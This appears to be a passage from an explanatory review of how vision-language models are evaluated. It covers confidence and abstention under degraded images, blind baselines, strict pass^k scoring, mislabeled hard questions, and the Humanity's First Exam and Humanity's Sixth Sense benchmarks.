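Both families replied that they couldn't tell about half the time, but only Claude's stated confidence gave a warning in the other cases. This makes Claude's replies useful for deciding when to zoom. Sending tiles only after an unsure reply gave Sonnet 82.9% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for always sending them, and used about a third fewer image tokens. For Gemini, the same rule lowered accuracy by about 3 points. These are smaller models running at a low reasoning level, so the results may not hold for Claude Fable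 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Gemini was much more cautious with printed codes too small to read. It claimed to have read them, or gave high confidence, at most 14% of the time. Vohra and Xu suggest the format explains the difference, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess while a five-character code doesn't.

The codes also show how a confidence score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly judged 98% of the unreadable codes to be unreadable, with high confidence. Without those answers, the scores would look like severe overconfidence.

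### Fog and the wording of "I don't know"

Fog makes it possible to follow accuracy and confidence as a picture gradually becomes useless. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify an object in a red box from four options. The share of an object's light that gets through the fog is

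t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

where z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. For an object 13.8 metres away, the median distance in these scenes, 42% gets through at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and 0.1% at 7.8 metres.

The accuracy of Qwen3-VL 2B fell from 99% on clear pictures to 74% in fog with 15.6 metres of visibility, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25%, the level of guessing, at 3.9 metres. Its confidence hardly changed: in the thickest fog, the model still gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.81 and reported a confidence of 90%. The probability was 0.82 for a plain grey rectangle, so it is a poor guide to whether the model can see anything. Three of the other models were also overconfident in thick fog, while SmolVLM2 gave low probabilities throughout.

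Adding an explicit option to decline, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", worked much better. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, the four overconfident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. When the option was worded "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL 2B's rate fell from 85% to 53%, though two of the other models' rates hardly changed.

It isn't enough for a model to decline often, because it also has to answer when it can identify the object. SmolVLM2 chose the longer option for 96% of the clear pictures, even though it could identify 85% of the objects in them.

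The option to decline had almost no effect on yes-or-no questions. The models nearly always answered "no" in thick fog when asked whether the object was, for example, a bus, and the four overconfident models declined at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres. This matters for the decision tree because its recognition check uses the same kind of question. When a model stops answering "yes" to a damaged picture of the frog, its "no" could mean that the animal looks like another species or that the model can't make out the animal at all.

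### Abstaining without being asked

Most users don't give the model an option to decline, so He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, compared a prompt that just asked the question with one that asked whether the question was answerable. They tested both prompts on 300 questions about unedited photographs. Half of the questions couldn't be answered from the photograph.

| Models | Prompt | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions accepted |
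|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open | Question only | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| Eight open | "Is it answerable?" | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three commercial | Question only | 16.3% | 98.0% |
| Three commercial | "Is it answerable?" | 94.9% | 68.4% |

The models could evidently detect many of the gaps but rarely acted on them. However, when asked whether questions were answerable, the commercial models rejected almost a third of those that the picture could answer.

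In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a direction in the model's internal vectors, computed from the answerability prompt, also separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model received only the question. Given one question of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. He and Chen suggest that ordinary training rewards models for answering, and that this outweighs the internal sign that evidence is missing.

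Their remedy, Rep2Act, trains the model to write a decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before its reasoning and answer. One part of the training minimizes

loss = max(0, γ − s(v_A − v_U))

where v_A and v_U are the model's raw values for the two letters, s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and γ is the margin by which the right letter should win. Another part makes the text that follows agree with the letter. After training, Qwen2.5-VL 3B made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 86.3% of the test questions, up from 56.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 59.3% to 88.7%.

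One Qwen model wrote both the training and test questions, and another checked the unanswerable ones, so the method may work less well on questions from other sources. On TUBench, an older test of unanswerable questions, the trained 3-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 53.3%, about a point above GPT-4o. But TUBench is a weak check, because on one part of it, where the makers had blanked out table cells, He and Chen found that a probe could spot the unanswerable items with over 99% accuracy from the picture alone.

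## What benchmark scores show about the weakest cases

A benchmark score is an average over questions the benchmark's makers chose, graded against their answers. A model can score well without using the pictures, and a high average can hide questions that it nearly always gets wrong. A score can also be too low if the makers kept only questions that models failed or if some of their answers are wrong.

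### Answers that don't depend on the picture

To look for shortcuts of this kind, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, ran 23 benchmarks in four ways:

- Normal: the picture and the question belong together.
- Text only: the question comes with a picture from another item.
- Image only: the picture comes with a question from another item, but the original answer options stay.
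- Random: both the picture and the question come from other items.

The text-only condition is a blind baseline that uses an unrelated real picture instead of a blank one, but that picture may happen to suggest one of the wrong options.

The main results are the majority vote of three open Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. These are their scores on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Normal | Text only | Image only | Random |
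|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is this object in the picture?) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general) | 80% | 34% | 70% | 28% |

On MMMU, the models score only 7 points higher with the right picture than with a wrong one. A score of 45% is therefore weak evidence of how well they interpret images, and damaging the pictures could not lower it by much.

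Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the picture and the question: POPE, MME, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. V*'s inclusion is reassuring because much of the evidence about small details comes from it. But an overall score can still hide shortcuts. On the COCO questions about the relative positions of objects, the models got 54% right with a wrong picture, compared with 32% in the random condition.

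The 70% image-only score on MMBench is less worrying than it looks. In one example, the picture shows two creatures and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". A person could guess the question from the options and then answer it from the picture. The score shows that the question adds little. Madaan and colleagues fairly treat this as a failure to combine picture and text, but it isn't a failure of vision, because the model still has to understand the picture to answer.

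Newer models showed much the same pattern. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 88% on MMBench normally and 75% with the wrong question.

A blind baseline, which is a model's score without the pictures, should itself be compared with chance. MMStar has 1,500 questions, and its makers removed those that language models could answer without the picture. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three small models on it with and without the pictures. Average accuracy was the same both times on 303 questions, or 20.2%, but when the researchers shuffled the blind results among the questions, 17.0% still matched by chance. The matches therefore don't show that a fifth of the questions can be answered without a picture. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without the picture on only 26.

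A low blind baseline can also mislead, because a model that declines to guess will score low even on questions it could have answered. Without pictures, GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 10.3% with pictures.

Removing pictures had a much larger effect in *NoteVQA* (AllSpark Team, 2026), a set of 252 questions that users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu posted with photographs. Many are about sick pets, spoiled food or possibly fake goods. The team prepared reference answers that combine text with further pictures, then had a model write new questions about those answers. On the questions that depended on the added pictures, Qwen3.5-397B scored 20.7% from the text alone and 97.0% with the pictures. On questions that the text could answer, it scored about 98% with or without the pictures.

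This confirms that the first group of questions depends on the pictures, but it doesn't show that the model is good at using pictures in general. None of the tests used the users' own photographs. The team had dropped every question that the same model couldn't answer with the pictures, which nearly guaranteed a score close to 100%. Replacing each picture with a numbered placeholder raised accuracy from 20.7% to 31.3% without adding any visual information, so accuracy without pictures depends on the format. On the users' original questions, the best of nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 52.8%.

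### One miss in 24 tries

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question n times and c of the answers are right. Three measures summarise the result:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If we draw k of the n tries at random, pass@k is the chance that at least one is right and pass^k is the chance that all k are.

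In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the strictest score applies pass^k to a family of four related prompts by multiplying their four values. Each model gets six tries per prompt, and k is 4. If a model misses once in all 24 tries, the scores are:

- Ordinary accuracy: 23/24 = 96%
- pass^4 for each prompt without a miss: 15/15 = 1
- pass^4 for the prompt with one miss: 5/15 = 1/3
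- The whole family: 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3

The chance that four tries on every prompt all succeed is therefore one in three. A second miss on the same prompt would reduce it to one in fifteen, and a third to zero. The score for one family is very coarse, so it is informative only when averaged over many families.

A score that requires every answer to be right falls quickly even when errors are rare and unrelated. If each try has a 1% chance of failing, 16 tries in a row will all succeed only 85% of the time. One example is PerceptionRubrics, a test presented at the 2026 ICML conference, in which models describe 1,038 detailed pictures and a grader checks each description against a list of essential facts. Sina's *霍普金斯大学与StepFun联手，打造能真正"看懂"图片的AI评估标准* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite got 95.59% of the individual facts right, but all the essential facts right for only 82.85% of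 the pictures. The researchers call this a reliability gap. With about four essential facts per picture, independent errors would leave about 84% of pictures fully correct, so the 4% error rate explains nearly all of the gap.

### Wrong labels among the hardest questions

When most models pass a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from questions that models fail. But those failures can include correct answers marked wrong because the official answer is wrong.

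To measure this effect, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used 50,000 ImageNet pictures that people had since labelled again. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. Among the 1,892 pictures that all 66 of a group of image classifiers got wrong, the figure was 61%. The relationship is

wrong labels among the pictures kept = π × c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of mislabelled pictures that the selection keeps, and f is the share of all pictures that it keeps. About 21% of the mislabelled pictures were among those that every classifier failed, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones:

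11.1% × 0.21 / 0.038 ≈ 61%

Only 11% of the pictures that every classifier failed were suitable for a hard test, meaning they were correctly labelled and showed a single object.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and matching models. For models that answer questions, Guo counted how often annotators disagreed about the answers in VQA v2, an older set of questions about photographs. Disputed answers were more common among the questions that models failed, much as wrong labels had been. But AdVQA, a published set built to be hard for models, had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2.

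Careful checking by people seems to limit labelling errors. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a classifier got wrong and that people then picked out as clear. About 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Even there, correcting the answers changed the best model's score by only about one point, so a benchmark can have many wrong labels without distorting the top scores much.

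Benchmarks that do require the picture also contain wrong labels. According to *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), nearly one in ten POPE questions has a wrong or ambiguous label. In POPE and several other test sets, the auditor examined 837 questions where nearly all models disagreed with the label, and flagged 722 of the labels as wrong. The auditor flagged only 6 of 218 labels in a random comparison group.

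Agreement among models doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 MMStar questions on which every readable answer was the same and differed from the official one. But when two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, so many of the 134 may be shared mistakes. Automatic checks can also miss errors, because a model trained on consistently wrong labels learns to agree with them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that an automatic check of a set of scanned documents estimated 2% to 6% wrong labels, while a review found wrong or uncertain labels on 11.8% of the test pages.

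Comparisons between two versions of the same question, such as measurements of the text-image accuracy gap, are less affected by wrong labels because both versions have the same official answer.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, published this benchmark in November 2026 to measure how reliably models handle very easy tasks. They began with failures that people had shared on social media and sorted them into 23 skills, such as counting objects or following a simple rule. They then built the test in five steps:

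1. They wrote new prompts and kept those on which at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable model. This produced 321 prompts.
2. They wrote four variants of each prompt by changing names, order or layout. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant. This left 315 families of five prompts.
3. Four people tried each original prompt without tools. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people had solved the prompt.
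4. They checked the remaining 251 families and dropped 115 for problems such as ambiguity, wrong official answers or variants that changed the task.
5. They removed one variant from each family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 prompts.

The fourth step removed 46% of the families that had passed the human test. This fits Guo's finding that selecting for failure collects faulty questions, although some of the removed families had other problems, such as with automatic grading.

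Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 prompts, and most of these pictures came from an image generator. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. (The answer is four.) The researchers ran 18 models, including the strongest public models of late 2026, which few of the other experiments on these weaknesses have covered. The table shows seven of them. The last three columns give the strict score, the chance of success on all 16 tries:

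| Model | One try | All 16 tries | Mathematics and rules | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

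The nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on families without pictures and 64% to 89% on families with them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 8 points lower on families with pictures than on those without, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 points lower. Refusals also counted as failures, and they lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points.

For the twelve best models, the chance that at least one of the 16 tries succeeded was between 99.3% and 100%. This lenient measure requires success on only one of the four prompts, so a model that always solves three prompts and never solves the fourth would get 100% on it and 0% on the strict measure. A high lenient score is therefore not enough to conclude, as Kelly and colleagues do, that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and instead fail to use it consistently.

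GPT-6.2 Astra gets nearly every prompt either always right or always wrong. In four tries at a prompt, it has a 97.9% chance of at least one right answer and a 97.5% chance of four right answers. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never solved in six tries.

Models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. A wrong official answer could produce this pattern, but the variant had passed the researchers' check.

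People solved 90.8% of the 136 original prompts kept in the test. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than that on a single try, although their scores also cover the variants. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers dropped prompts that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody measured how often people would get all 16 tries right. If their errors were independent, they would do so only about 21% of the time, so the strict scores don't show that models are less reliable than people.

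People and models differ more clearly in which categories are hard for them. On the original prompts, before the human filter, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rules (76%). The models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rules. The models were tested on a smaller set of prompts, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 label the causes of the wrong answers. It attributed 73% to visual perception, including 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting. It attributed 8% to models answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to visual perception, but no humans checked the labels. Most of the errors came from weaker models. The two lowest-scoring models produced about a third of the 5,552 wrong answers, while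 GPT-6.2 Astra produced about 73.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

The data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian built another test of things that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes 522 questions about what a scene implies but doesn't show directly, based on 288 pictures and 234 video clips. One example in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows horses pulling ploughs and asks whether certain chains are carrying the load. The chains are taut, which means they are, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that the chains hang slack.

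Trained annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of independent review reduced them to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Reviewers rejected questions that required special knowledge or had a debatable answer. They also rejected any question that a sharp close-up would settle, so the benchmark is not another test of small details. The paper does not describe removing questions because models could answer them. The selection did favour people, though, because reviewers had to agree on the answer to every question they kept.

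Twenty annotators scored 93.1%. Of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. On pictures alone, people scored 94.1% and GPT-6 Astra 55.6%. The paper has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, which is suitably low for a blind baseline. Elorian writes that a model can't pass by guessing, but the paper reports that the blind successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where a guess will sometimes be right.

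Wrong labels can't explain much of the 40-point gap, because people's answers matched the official ones 93.1% of the time. Strict grading isn't the main reason either, because although an answer has to meet every criterion, 71.5% of the questions have only one. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers, and models from OpenAI and Google gave the same grades over 95% of the time.

The researchers attribute 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to inferring something unseen, and 5% to faulty logic. The perception category is broad and includes misjudging an object's size or which way it faces, so it can rank first even though the test excludes questions that require only seeing.

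### When more reasoning helps

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. In Humanity's First Exam, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score on mathematics and rules from 55.1% to 97.5%. Its strict score on vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, a difference of fewer than two of the 51 vision families. If a model has misread the picture, reasoning longer may not correct the mistake.

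The results from Humanity's Sixth Sense are more mixed. Judging by the published scores for each question type, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from about 40% at medium effort to 50% at maximum effort. (The 50% figure is a little below the main result of 53.6%, so it may come from a different run.) Claude Opus 5.5 gained only about 2 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost nothing.

Guo and colleagues conclude that performance on the test does not depend mainly on deliberate reasoning, and note that more effort sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about what had happened before the scene fell 14 points from one effort level to a higher one, but there are only 50 such questions, so the drop amounts to seven answers. The gain of about 10 points over all 522 questions is better evidence, and it suggests that reasoning helps this model considerably.

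Letting a model look at the picture again can help more. The researchers ran four models inside Claude Code or Codex, programs that let a model take many steps and use tools. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. Both also used over 42,000 tokens of reasoning per question, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tools. GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored highest, at 59.3%.

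Across the four models, errors from missed visual cues fell from 154 to 110, while mistakes about depth, such as treating objects that overlap in the picture as touching, barely changed, from 102 to 101. This may be because enlarging part of a flat picture can reveal a cue but adds no information about distance.

### Why neither test gives an everyday error rate

A model's error rate in everyday use depends on what people ask it:

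everyday error rate = Σ wᵢ eᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of questions of type i and eᵢ is the error rate on that type. Both tests help to estimate eᵢ for some unusual types of question, but neither measures wᵢ. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails half of the questions that resemble Humanity's Sixth Sense. If they make up 1% of everyday questions, they add half a percentage point to its error rate. If they make up 20%, they add 10 points.

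Humanity's First Exam leaves out questions that the models used to build it always answered correctly, and such questions may make up most everyday use. The filter is fairly mild, since one failure in 20 tries was enough to keep a prompt. A prompt that every model failed 5% of the time would still have a 64% chance of being kept. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so those models' own failures did not affect which prompts were kept.

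Models could also perform worse in some uses than on these benchmarks. Generated pictures are often clearer than the photographs people take in poor light or from too far away, and Humanity's Sixth Sense excludes questions that require expert knowledge.

*NoteVQA* is closer to everyday use because its questions come from real people, but it isn't a representative sample either. *NoteVQA* selected 252 questions from 5.24 million posts and judged their difficulty by one model's consistency over ten tries. People may also be more likely to post a question publicly when they couldn't find the answer themselves. Measuring an everyday error rate would require a random sample of the pictures and questions people send to a model, with answers checked by experts.
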